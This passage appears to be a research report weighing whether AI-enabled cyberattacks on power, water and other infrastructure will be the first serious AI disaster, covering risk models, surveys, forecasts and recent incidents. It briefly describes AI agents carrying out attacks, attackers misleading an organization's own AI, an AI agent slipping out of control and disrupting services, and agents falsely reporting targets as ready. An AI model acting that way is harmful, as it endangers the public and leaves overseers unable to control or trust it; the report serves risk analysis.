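Huge blackouts are too rare to count, but smaller attacks leave some data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a model for the research organization SaferAI that estimates the expected harm from a given type of attack:

Yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker each year × chance of success × damage per success

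Suppose 20 groups each attempt five cyberattacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million (invented figures). The expected harm is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 30%, the expected harm nearly triples to $286 million a year, even though AI hasn't transformed any part of the attack.

The chance of success is itself a product, because the attackers have to complete every necessary step. In this invented example, AI helps only with the two steps that get the attackers into the control network:

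| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | 60% | 90% |
| Cross to the control network | 40% | 60% |
| Work out the process | 50% | 50% |
| Cause an outage | 50% | 50% |
| Sustain it | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 3% | 6.75% |

Each percentage assumes that the attackers have completed the earlier steps. This matters because a utility that is careless about one defense tends to be careless about the others. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all utilities would stop neither while the other half would stop both. Each step would work at 50% of utilities, and multiplying those figures gives a 25% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The correct figure is 50%, because an attacker who completes the first step always completes the second.

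Errors multiply as well, so an expert who underestimates each of five steps by a fifth ends up with about a third of the true chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's work, suspected that asking experts directly about the yearly harm would give better estimates. That would avoid compounding errors, but it would also hide why experts disagree. Murray and colleagues' approach at least shows whether two experts disagree about the number of attackers or about what happens inside the plant.

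### Nine scenarios and mostly simulated experts

Murray and colleagues classified attackers with a RAND scale of operational capacity, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They modeled nine scenarios:

| Level | Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Redirecting invoice payments |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Extortion with stolen data; selling stolen logins |
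| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | Leading hacking institutions, mostly of states | Power disruption at a mid-sized utility; power disruption at a large utility |
| OC5 | Top units of the most capable states | Spying on a weapons maker |

For each scenario, the researchers used past attacks and other data to estimate the risk without AI. To work out how much AI of a given ability would change that risk, they measured ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from schemes that reward people for reporting them.

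Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Each had to give 50 estimates per round, which was hard even for specialists. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

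For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the simulated estimates for power grids are similarly low, the model understates AI's effect there, but nobody has tested this.

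With the AI available at the time, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for ransomware against large firms and espionage by top states. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is possible, but part of the fall was probably an artifact of the method.

For quantities, the model calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the estimates of damage without AI are $0.5 million (lowest), $1 million (most likely) and $20 million (highest), the average is $4.1 million. If a simulated expert then estimates $1 million, $1.5 million and $3 million for an attack with AI, the average falls to $1.7 million, even though the most likely damage has risen by half. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts narrowed their ranges in this way.

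### Two attacks on electric utilities

Both power scenarios were among the seven in which AI raised expected harm, and AI also raised the chance of a successful attack in both. Both effects grew when the model assumed an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. At that level, the number of attackers targeting large utilities rose relative to the number targeting smaller ones. But the number of successful attacks each year rose less at the large utility than at the smaller one, which suggests that the large utility remained hard to attack successfully in the model.

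For the large utility, the simulated experts estimated that AI in October 2025 couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits but would once it could solve all the benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues present the results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The two scenarios differ greatly in size. The mid-sized utility serves about 500,000 customers, of whom tens of thousands lose power for hours or days. If 50,000 customers, or about 125,000 people, lost power for two days, the damage at GovAI's rate would be $36 million, far below any threshold for a serious disaster. At the large utility, about a million customers, or roughly 2.5 million people, lose power. Six hours without power would cost about $90 million, and the damage would reach $1 billion after nearly three days.

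The attackers in the large scenario want to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without provoking clear retaliation. The scenario could produce a serious disaster, but at GovAI's rate, an outage would have to last between five and six days to cause $2 billion in losses. To keep the power off that long, the attackers would have to do lasting damage or stop crews from closing breakers by hand, as crews did in Ukraine.

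The risk model's AI baseline, from October 2025, is now badly out of date. It assumed an AI that solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. By the spring of 2026, leading models had solved nearly all of the UK AI Security Institute's longest hacking tasks, so the results for an AI that solves every benchmark task are probably a better guide to current risk. Judging by how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones, anyone could probably download a model that matched the October 2025 baseline at hacking by the summer of 2026.

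Newer AI may not bring the full increase that the risk model predicts. Neither benchmark tests whether AI understands a power grid, and the model assumes that defenses stay the same while attackers improve, so it may overestimate what AI's abilities achieve in a plant. It may also underestimate the abilities of the strongest AI, because it has no setting for AI that can do more than solve all the benchmark tasks.

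The scenarios leave out some ways of attacking utilities. Murray and colleagues dropped scenarios in which amateurs attack infrastructure because they considered them unrealistic. They also note that their method works poorly for attacks that don't yet happen, because it multiplies the current number of attackers, and any multiple of zero is zero. In both power scenarios, the attackers cross from the office network to the control systems, which the attackers in Minnesota didn't need to do.

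The model's main output, expected harm, also isn't quite what someone predicting a disaster needs. An expected harm of $100 million a year could mean a hundred attacks a year that each cost $1 million, or one attack a century that costs $10 billion, and only the latter would be a serious disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model extreme events separately and that some decision-makers would prefer to know the chance of harm above a given amount.

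### Whether agents could supply the coordination

GovAI treats coordination as the main obstacle, but SaferAI's formula has no term for it. The formula adds up separate attacks over a year, so twenty outages that each cut off 50,000 people for a day count as a million person-days whether they happen over twelve months or on one morning. Only if they happen on the same morning do they meet the threshold of a million people without a service for a day. When they are spread over the year, none is a serious disaster, and neighboring utilities can send crews to help with each. SaferAI's model is therefore better evidence of how often single utilities fail than of whether many fail together.

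*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that skilled labor has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing it. If so, AI would also remove much of the difficulty of coordinating attacks on many sites. Suppose an attack on 100 sites takes 2,000 hours of specialist work per site, or a year's work for 100 people in total. If agents do 90% of it, the share Anthropic estimated for the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign, ten people could do the rest in a year, and a group that small is easier to keep secret.

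Faster preparation would help the attackers even more. With a 1% monthly risk of discovery at each of 100 sites, cutting the preparation from twelve months to two raises the chance of staying undetected at every site from about 1 in 170,000 to about 13%. If the agents' speed makes them easier to notice and the monthly risk rises to 3%, the chance over two months falls to about 0.2%. Agents that use the same methods at every site would also leave similar traces, so a utility that detected them could tell the others what to look for.

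*Superintelligence Strategy* expects AI programs to "coordinate assaults across multiple targets simultaneously", and *Tipping the Scales* (2025) suggests that future systems could conduct entire attacks "at machine speed and scale". The Taiwan campaign is an early example, but the agents there attacked office systems, where a false report did the attackers little harm. In a planned cascade, the whole plan could depend on a site that an agent had wrongly reported as ready.

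AI agents can probably supply much of the labor for a large attack and some of the planning. There is little evidence that they can supply reliable knowledge of many different plants, or sustain an attack for a week while engineers try to stop it. However, CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* warns that an attack on several sectors would probably disrupt communications, and that CISA lacks clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis. These coordination problems could slow recovery, which would reduce what the attackers have to do to prolong the outage.

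Attackers may also be able to avoid the coordination problem by finding something that many targets share. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* calls this accumulation risk, the chance that one point of failure causes losses in several sectors at once. Power grids are changing in ways that could raise or lower it. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that spreading generation over many solar panels and batteries multiplies the targets an attacker must disrupt. But it notes that new companies are gaining control of many of these small sources, and an attacker who breached one such company might not have to attack the sources separately.

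Centrii, a company that assesses cyber risk for energy businesses, modeled a coordinated attack on batteries in Texas. According to Batteries International, the company found that compromising about 1,500 units, or 5.4% of the fleet, could destabilize the grid and affect 30 million people. The estimated damage of $12 billion to $65 billion implies an outage of about three to 15 days at GovAI's rate, which is long for a cascade that leaves most equipment intact. Centrii has a commercial interest in the subject. Business Quarter's *Battery cyber-risk model puts billions in focus* (2026) describes the company's similar figures for Britain as simulated scenarios, not forecasts.

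A worm avoids much of the coordination problem because it spreads by itself. According to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the main obstacle is developing exploits that work on widely used software without any action by the user. GovAI asked a small group of security experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI removed that obstacle for a quarter of moderately skilled attackers. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

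GovAI stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, but the estimates fit the record of costly attacks on office software. AI that becomes very good at finding exploits in this software could make another NotPetya much more likely. Such a worm could shut down hospitals and ports, even if the AI could not black out half the United States.

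## Forecasts and expert judgement

Many people have predicted a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, but very few have said it will come before other kinds of AI disaster. Demis Hassabis came closest in December 2025, when he told Axios that energy and water were the most obvious vulnerable target, but he did not compare cyberattacks with other possible AI disasters, such as plane crashes or military accidents.

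The larger group predicts only that a serious attack will or could happen. Michael Hayden, for example, called one "assured", and Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at CSIS, imagines power, banks and telephones failing across the United States in 2030 and finds this "unnervingly plausible". Someone could agree with both and still expect an AI accident to kill a hundred people first.

### Surveys that compare AI risks

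Few surveys compare cyberattacks with other AI disasters, and none includes the exact question of which will come first. The closest is a survey conducted from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

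Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

Forecasters most commonly expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This only partly supports the claim, because an error without an attacker would make the claim false. If errors and cyberattacks together had half the probability, split equally, and military systems had a quarter, cyberattacks would only tie with military systems, and some of those cyberattacks would hit targets other than infrastructure.

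Still, the threshold was hard for cyberattacks to meet. An outage would have to be as large as the one in GovAI's grid scenario to cost $100 billion, so most infrastructure attacks could qualify only by killing 50 people, which a plane crash does much more easily. Forecasters put cyberattacks near the top anyway, which is some evidence for the claim.

The institute also asked experts to forecast losses from cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages, to cause much of the increase. AI could therefore add tens of billions of dollars to the cost of cybercrime without any single event that counts as a disaster.

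*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If nobody took extra precautions, they gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21.0% chance and "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely.

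The survey can't show that cyberattacks rank first, because its weapons category also includes biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons. Hacking ability also appears under dangerous capabilities, so cyber risk is split between two categories.

Weapons and cyberattacks were among the top three concerns of 26.8% of the experts, a larger share than for any other risk. Concentration of power came second with 23.5%, a difference of about nine people. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have included each risk.

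### Seven experts, several different disasters

When Axios interviewed seven former officials and security experts in February 2026, it assumed in its question that a major AI-enabled cyberattack would happen, so their answers can't show whether they expected some other AI disaster sooner. The seven also described quite different events.

Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, feared a deliberate blackout. He thought AI would help an adversary get deep into sensitive systems, cut the power and disable the backups. Such an attacker would have to complete the hardest steps of an industrial attack and would need a reason to risk American retaliation.

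In the accident Paul Nakasone describes, someone loses control of an AI agent, and it disrupts a poorly protected service such as water or food. This requires much less than a deliberate attack, but nobody would be working to make the outage spread or last. According to Axios, the experts generally considered an unintended escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

Jen Easterly expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy". In her full quotations in the Axios newsletter, she described attackers who mislead an organization's own AI systems, so that the AI works as designed and still does harm. Such an attack could easily look like a malfunction, so investigators might record the first AI-enabled infrastructure disaster as an accident.

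Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, listed possible targets, with utilities first, followed by communications, health care, and logistics and travel. He expected an attack on one industry or a few targets, because attackers wouldn't waste their best tools on everything. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, worried most about hospitals. Chris Inglis was concerned that AI would make officials too confident and more willing to act aggressively.

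These differences don't necessarily make a disaster less likely. If Panetta's, Nakasone's and Easterly's scenarios each independently had a 10% chance over five years (invented figures), the chance of at least one would be about 27%. But the experts' general agreement gives little support to any one scenario. A prediction that covers a blackout, an accident and a quiet change of tactics is also hard to prove wrong.

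Axios also printed 14 predictions from readers. Twelve came from people at companies, nearly all of which sell security products. Axios listed only five of the 14 under critical infrastructure. The rest included data theft, automated fraud and corrupted financial systems, so even people considering a major cyberattack didn't all expect it to hit a utility.

### The warning of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter signed by more than 100 organizations. The letter warns that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and names hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure as at risk. The signatories also think that AI gives defenders a limited period in which to fix old weaknesses. They do not compare cyberattacks with other AI disasters. They also give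 no probability or level of harm, so thousands of small break-ins would be enough to make their forecast correct.

The signatories fall into several groups:

- AI and cloud companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026)
- makers of hardware and business software, among them AMD, Dell, IBM, Oracle and Adobe, as Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*
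- security and payment companies such as CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard, named in The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026)
- banks, insurers and telecommunications companies

By the next day there were more than 120, according to *Big Tech calls for cyber-defense before AI attacks surge* (Truță, 2026), an article published by the security company Bitdefender.

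Many of these companies sell what the letter recommends. It recommends that organizations use AI for defense, with cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. It also recommends that governments fund cyber defense and expand the programs that give approved defenders access to powerful models. AI companies could gain customers if these recommendations were followed, and security companies could benefit even if the letter only raised alarm.

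That is a good reason not to treat the letter as neutral evidence, but the interests involved differ. Banks and card companies are mostly potential victims and would have to pay for better defenses. The letter also asks AI companies to provide significant funding and hands-on help to operators with little money.

### Predictions with deadlines

Forecasting questions are easier to score than interviews or open letters, and the table shows four. dschwarz and will_aldred asked the infrastructure question on Metaculus. Metaculus also published two related questions, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) and *Will a stock exchange halt trading for >24 hours* (2023). The closest to a successor is a question the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened in December 2025.

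| Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Final forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | End of 2024 | 84 | 0.5% | No |
| Major cyberattack that uses a language model in an important way | End of 2024 | 132 | 0.4% | No |
| Stock exchange halted for over 24 hours because of AI | End of 2024 | 73 | 0.3% | No |
| State-linked, AI-enabled attack that disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country | June 30, 2026 | 67 | 4% | No |

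The Metaculus forecasters were right to give low probabilities, but these results hardly test their judgment. Someone who had given the infrastructure disaster a 5% chance would also have expected it not to happen, so its absence favors the 0.5% forecast by a factor of only about 1.05 (0.995/0.95). The figures are also final forecasts, and almost any event looks unlikely when the deadline is close.

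The infrastructure and stock exchange questions opened on the same day, which allows a crude comparison between two kinds of AI disaster. The forecasts, 0.5% and 0.3%, differ too little to mean much. Forecasters also gave the infrastructure disaster a slightly higher chance than a major cyberattack using a language model, although the threshold for harm was far lower for the cyberattack.

The threshold in RAND's question was much easier to meet, since a two-hour outage could be enough. The forecasters' final estimate of 4% may partly reflect doubt about whether some earlier attack would count. The question closed 25 days before the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. If the deadline had been the end of July, the answer could have depended almost entirely on whether those attackers had used AI.

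Another Metaculus question, listed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's, counts against the claim. In about October 2025, forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. At a constant rate, that is about 0.26 such accidents a year. AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure would have to happen at that rate just to be as likely as these accidents to come first, even if no other kind of AI disaster were possible.

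Forecasters gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant US blackout before 2028, or about 0.05 such blackouts a year. This rate doesn't directly test the claim, because it covers only the US and counts attacks on AI systems, whether or not the attackers use AI. But nothing in these questions suggests that forecasters expected infrastructure attacks to be more common than accidents.

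### Thirty-five years of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Warnings of a disastrous cyberattack long predate capable AI. Since 1991, American officials and commentators have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack with catastrophic physical effects. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study of the phrase's use from 1991 to 2016, finds that government officials did most to spread the idea and that the news media repeated it uncritically. The officials were often vague about who would attack, and often lacked evidence.

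In 2012 Leon Panetta warned of a cyberattack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and paralyze the nation (Lawson and Valeriano, 2020, *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*). In 2026 he told Axios that AI could "totally paralyze another country", which is much the same disaster he had warned of in 2012 without attributing it to AI.

Large groups of experts made similar predictions. In autumn 2004, the Pew Internet Project and Elon University asked 1,286 technology experts whether "at least one devastating attack" would hit information networks or the US power grid within ten years. Pew Research Center's *Technology experts and scholars foresee a bigger role for the internet* reports that 66% agreed. According to Elon University, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the prediction and 16% gave no answer, so agreement among those who answered was 79%. No attack blacked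 out the US grid in that time. Whether any attack on networks was "devastating" is harder to settle, because the survey didn't define the word, as SC Media noted in *The terrorists are coming… In ten years!*

The two organizations set a clearer threshold in a survey that ran from November 2013 to January 2014. Pew Research Center (2014) asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have caused "widespread harm to a nation's security and capacity to defend itself", meaning significant loss of life or tens of billions of dollars in losses. Of about 1,600 respondents, 61% said yes, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Major’ Hacking Attack in US Looms*. The respondents were not a random sample and included interested members of the public as well as experts.

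That majority was probably wrong, although not absurdly so. NotPetya came close to the financial threshold in 2017, but it didn't do comparable harm to any country's ability to defend itself, and the usual warnings were about power grids, not office software. C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) accepts that protecting infrastructure matters but calls the Pearl Harbor comparison "a dangerous distraction". Critics argue that the comparison left the United States focused on the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election.

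### Whether this warning is different

The case for discounting the present forecast is that security experts seem to predict disaster whatever the conditions. Suppose they would certainly warn if a disaster were coming, but would also warn 90% of the time if it weren't. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 20% should then raise it only to about 22% on hearing the warning (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)). By this reasoning, the false alarms make a new warning very weak evidence, but the danger could still be large and has to be estimated from other evidence.

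Respondents in 2004 also had reason to think that conditions had changed. One pointed to the growing number and sophistication of computer viruses, much as experts now point to AI.

The best reason to take current warnings more seriously than the earlier ones is that AI removes some of the obstacles that made those warnings wrong. Experts told Axios that AI doesn't fundamentally change how hackers break in, but it reduces the time and knowledge they need to understand specialized equipment. If a shortage of skilled people helped prevent a disaster in the past, the lack of one so far is weaker evidence about the future.

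Experts have also predicted AI's capabilities better than AI disasters. They had warned for years that AI models would carry out sophisticated, multi-step attacks, and in 2026 OpenAI's models did so against Hugging Face, without causing a disaster. According to Axios' July newsletter, people familiar with the case said the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks.

AI leaves other obstacles in place, such as states' fear of retaliation and crews who can restore power by hand, so it helps most the groups that have the motive but have lacked the skill. The false alarms are still a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts a date or a paralyzed country. They are a weaker reason to doubt a prediction of a smaller attack, costing perhaps a billion dollars, because NotPetya did at least that much harm without AI.

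Past exaggerated warnings about cyberattacks should change forecasts of when a serious attack will happen more than forecasts of which AI disaster will come first. Whether cyberattacks should move down that ranking depends on whether people have exaggerated the other AI dangers just as much.

### How much agreement counts for

Experts who agree may all be relying on the same few reports. Sulmeyer told Axios that it was "a very small step" from the espionage campaign in Anthropic's November 2025 report to attacks on hospitals. RAND's forecasters read about the same campaign in the background material for their question. Faulhaber's scenario relies on Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of it. If Anthropic overstated how much its model did by itself, or if Mythos would be less effective against a defended network than the tests suggest, many of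 these experts will be wrong in the same direction.

By a standard formula, if n experts are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. If the correlation were 0.6, a number made up for illustration, Axios' seven experts would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and the 120 signatories of the August letter to about 1.7. At that correlation, adding more people who have read the same reports cannot raise the figure above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

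Superforecasters are a partial check on the experts, because they have less professional interest in cyber risk and have forecast other questions accurately. Their estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were close to the experts'. But they too had to rely on published reports, and nobody has yet been able to score their forecasts of a serious AI disaster.

The experts also agree much less when they give numbers. Forecasts from the institute's experts implied a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21% by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths or the same $100 billion. Part of the gap may be due to the survey's wider definition of catastrophe, which included severe damage to democracy and privacy. The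 80% forecast for AI malfunctions used a much lower financial threshold, which may partly explain why it is higher.

Expert judgment is more reliable where experts have had many cases to learn from. Senator Angus King warned Congress in 2021 that weak security at US water utilities was "an extremely dangerous situation", and in July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 water systems. He and others could tell the utilities were vulnerable from years of smaller intrusions. Experts have no comparable set of cases for judging whether an attack on a water utility will do serious harm before an AI-flown aircraft crashes or a military system fires at the wrong target.

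## Why no major outage has been attributed to AI

By December 5, 2026, no government or investigator had publicly blamed AI for a major failure of power, water, fuel, transport, communications or hospital care. The nearest case is an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. The department detected the attack on November 26 and took down several online services. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham confirmed AI's involvement to a parliamentary committee four days later.

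Whether the DWP cyberattack caused a major outage depends on what counts as the service. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reports that 8.4 million people couldn't reach their online Universal Credit accounts. According to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, the accounts came back after six days, while online services for pensions and disability benefits were still down. Six days without account access for 8.4 million people is about 50 million person-days, or 50 times the threshold of a million people without a service for a day.

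DWP (2026) said that regular payments were not affected and that about 2.5 million a day were due to continue. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* mentions some complaints of missed or delayed payments, and says 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines. People who are still paid on time have kept what they mainly depend on, so it seems more reasonable not to count the case as a major outage. But one could argue the other way, since claimants need their online accounts for some tasks. *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reports that the department had to promise that nobody would lose money over things they couldn't do while the accounts were unavailable.

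Burnham didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or whether AI agents had carried out the attack, so nobody outside the investigation can judge whether AI contributed materially.

Two other governments reported AI-enabled attacks that autumn, with much smaller effects:

- The European Commission detected an attack on October 22 and temporarily took down several applications. In KSL's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says*, a spokesperson confirms that the attackers used AI tools.
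- Canada's foreign ministry found a breach of its export-permit system on November 25 and restored the system three days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Canada Says Suspected AI-Enabled Cyberattack Hit Government Networks* (2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the attack had compromised some data (Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data*).

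On November 27, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) passed on a newspaper report of a cyberattack on Israel's power grid. The report did not confirm the cause and, as relayed, did not mention AI.

### Seven explanations

People have explained the absence of a major AI-enabled outage in several ways, and each explanation predicts something different.

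| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Physical control remains hard | AI-enabled attackers get into office systems but fail to disrupt equipment |
| Capable states are deterred or are saving their access | Long, quiet intrusions, with disruption mostly in wartime |
| Criminals prefer data and ransoms | Theft and locked office computers at utilities that keep running |
| Safeguards and defenders stop attacks | Many attempts that fail or end early |
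| Simple methods work without AI | Outages in which the attackers had no need of AI |
| AI use leaves little trace | Outages caused with unknown tools |
| Too little time has passed | A growing number of attempts, with the serious effects still to come |

Several of these can be true at once.

### Getting from the office to the machinery

The attacks on the British, Canadian and European governments all affected online services and office applications, and the attacker in Monterrey failed to get past the gateway to the water utility's controls. This pattern is consistent with the obstacle being control of physical equipment.

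The attackers who stopped pumps in American towns in July mostly needed only an exposed controller and a weak password, so briefly disrupting a small plant is not very hard, with or without AI. Disrupting many plants together and keeping them down is much harder, which is why GovAI sees coordination as the main limit. Technical difficulty is a good explanation for the lack of a major outage, but not for why investigators haven't attributed even a minor one to AI.

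Attacks are also becoming easier. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range that the UK AI Security Institute has built. The range had no planted flaws, which removes one of the objections to earlier ranges. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on December 1 with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

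That result is too recent to explain anything about the past year, when most attackers were using weaker models, but it offers a way to test whether a lack of skill has prevented major outages. If it has, outages should become noticeably more frequent once open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months. If they don't, attackers' motives or utilities' defenses probably matter more.

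### States that could but don't

The record fits fairly well with GovAI's view that fear of retaliation keeps the most capable states from attacking outside active conflict. Ukraine has suffered most of the known attacks on power grids, the blackout in Caracas came during a military operation, and the United States was at war with Iran when attackers hit its water systems.

Deterrence explains the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites less well. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) reports that Britain and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The attackers tried to use a destructive program even though Russia was not at war with Poland. Deterrence may still have limited what they attempted, but they may also have failed at what they tried.

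Small attacks can suit a state that wants attention without a war. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that infrastructure attracts states because even small disruptions are highly visible. A small water outage can frighten the public without giving the government much reason to retaliate. By this reasoning, states would cause more minor outages as AI made them easier, but would still avoid a major one.

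States at war that are willing to bomb power stations have little need for cyberattacks that might not work, because bombing is a more dependable way to cut off power. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, reports that Russian strikes had already caused prolonged blackouts in Kyiv when hackers replaced the power company's home page with propaganda, which made it harder for residents to cope with the outages.

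Some states may be saving their access to infrastructure for a future war. The five US agencies that warned about AI-written scripts think the attackers may be preparing to disrupt Siemens controllers later. This explanation is hard to test because, without a serious conflict, outsiders can't distinguish a state that is saving its access from one that has none.

AI could also weaken attackers' reason for holding access in reserve. Attackers who need two years to get into a grid operator's systems lose that work if they reveal themselves. If AI agents cut the time to two months, attackers could replace lost access fairly quickly, so they would give up less by launching a limited attack in peacetime. Restraint among states would then depend more on fear of retaliation.

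### Thieves who leave the power on

Most criminals have no obvious way to profit from a blackout. DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (October 2026) covered an intrusion that disrupted a rural electric cooperative's billing and telephones. The ransomware group INC Ransom said it had stolen data and threatened further disruption.

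Extortionists have some reason to prove that they can stop a utility's service, because the utility will pay more if it believes they can. They also have a reason to avoid causing a disaster, because a large outage brings in intelligence agencies as well as the police.

Criminals can cause a large outage without meaning to, as when Colonial shut down its pipeline because of ransomware on its office computers. Because they want money, they are unlikely to cause a week-long blackout deliberately, but this motive does much less to prevent accidental outages. If AI increases ransomware attacks on utilities and their suppliers, it should also increase these accidents.

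### Safeguards, defenders and precautionary shutdowns

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Organizations in several sectors reported attackers using software that lets AI agents run an attack. Compared with people, these agents work quickly, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little.

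The AI agents used in attacks so far have also been noisy, which makes them easy to detect. The NCSC thinks good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, since the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness. This is decent evidence that defenders stop many attacks, at least where they have basic security in place. Attacks may become harder to detect, because the designers of future tools could put more effort into stealth.

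There is less evidence that AI companies' safeguards have prevented a major outage. According to the NCSC, attackers use cheap open-weight models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers. Safeguards may still be keeping most attackers from using the very best models, which would lower the number of successful attacks without appearing in any report.

Defenders can also cause outages themselves. The DWP took its services offline as a precaution, the European Commission took down applications, and ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) describes similar warnings from Canada. This may well have prevented worse damage, but a claimant who couldn't log in for six days was affected just as much as if hackers had shut the service down. A utility that is unsure how far intruders have got must also decide whether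 to shut down as a precaution. AI-enabled attacks could therefore cause more outages even if defenders remove the attackers every time.

Fixing weaknesses in a hurry can itself cause outages. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security policy, says in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) that every attempt to fix a vulnerability may knock other systems offline. Such an outage would be an indirect effect of AI-enabled attacks, and it is hard to say whether anyone would count it as an AI-enabled attack.

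### Outages that needed no AI

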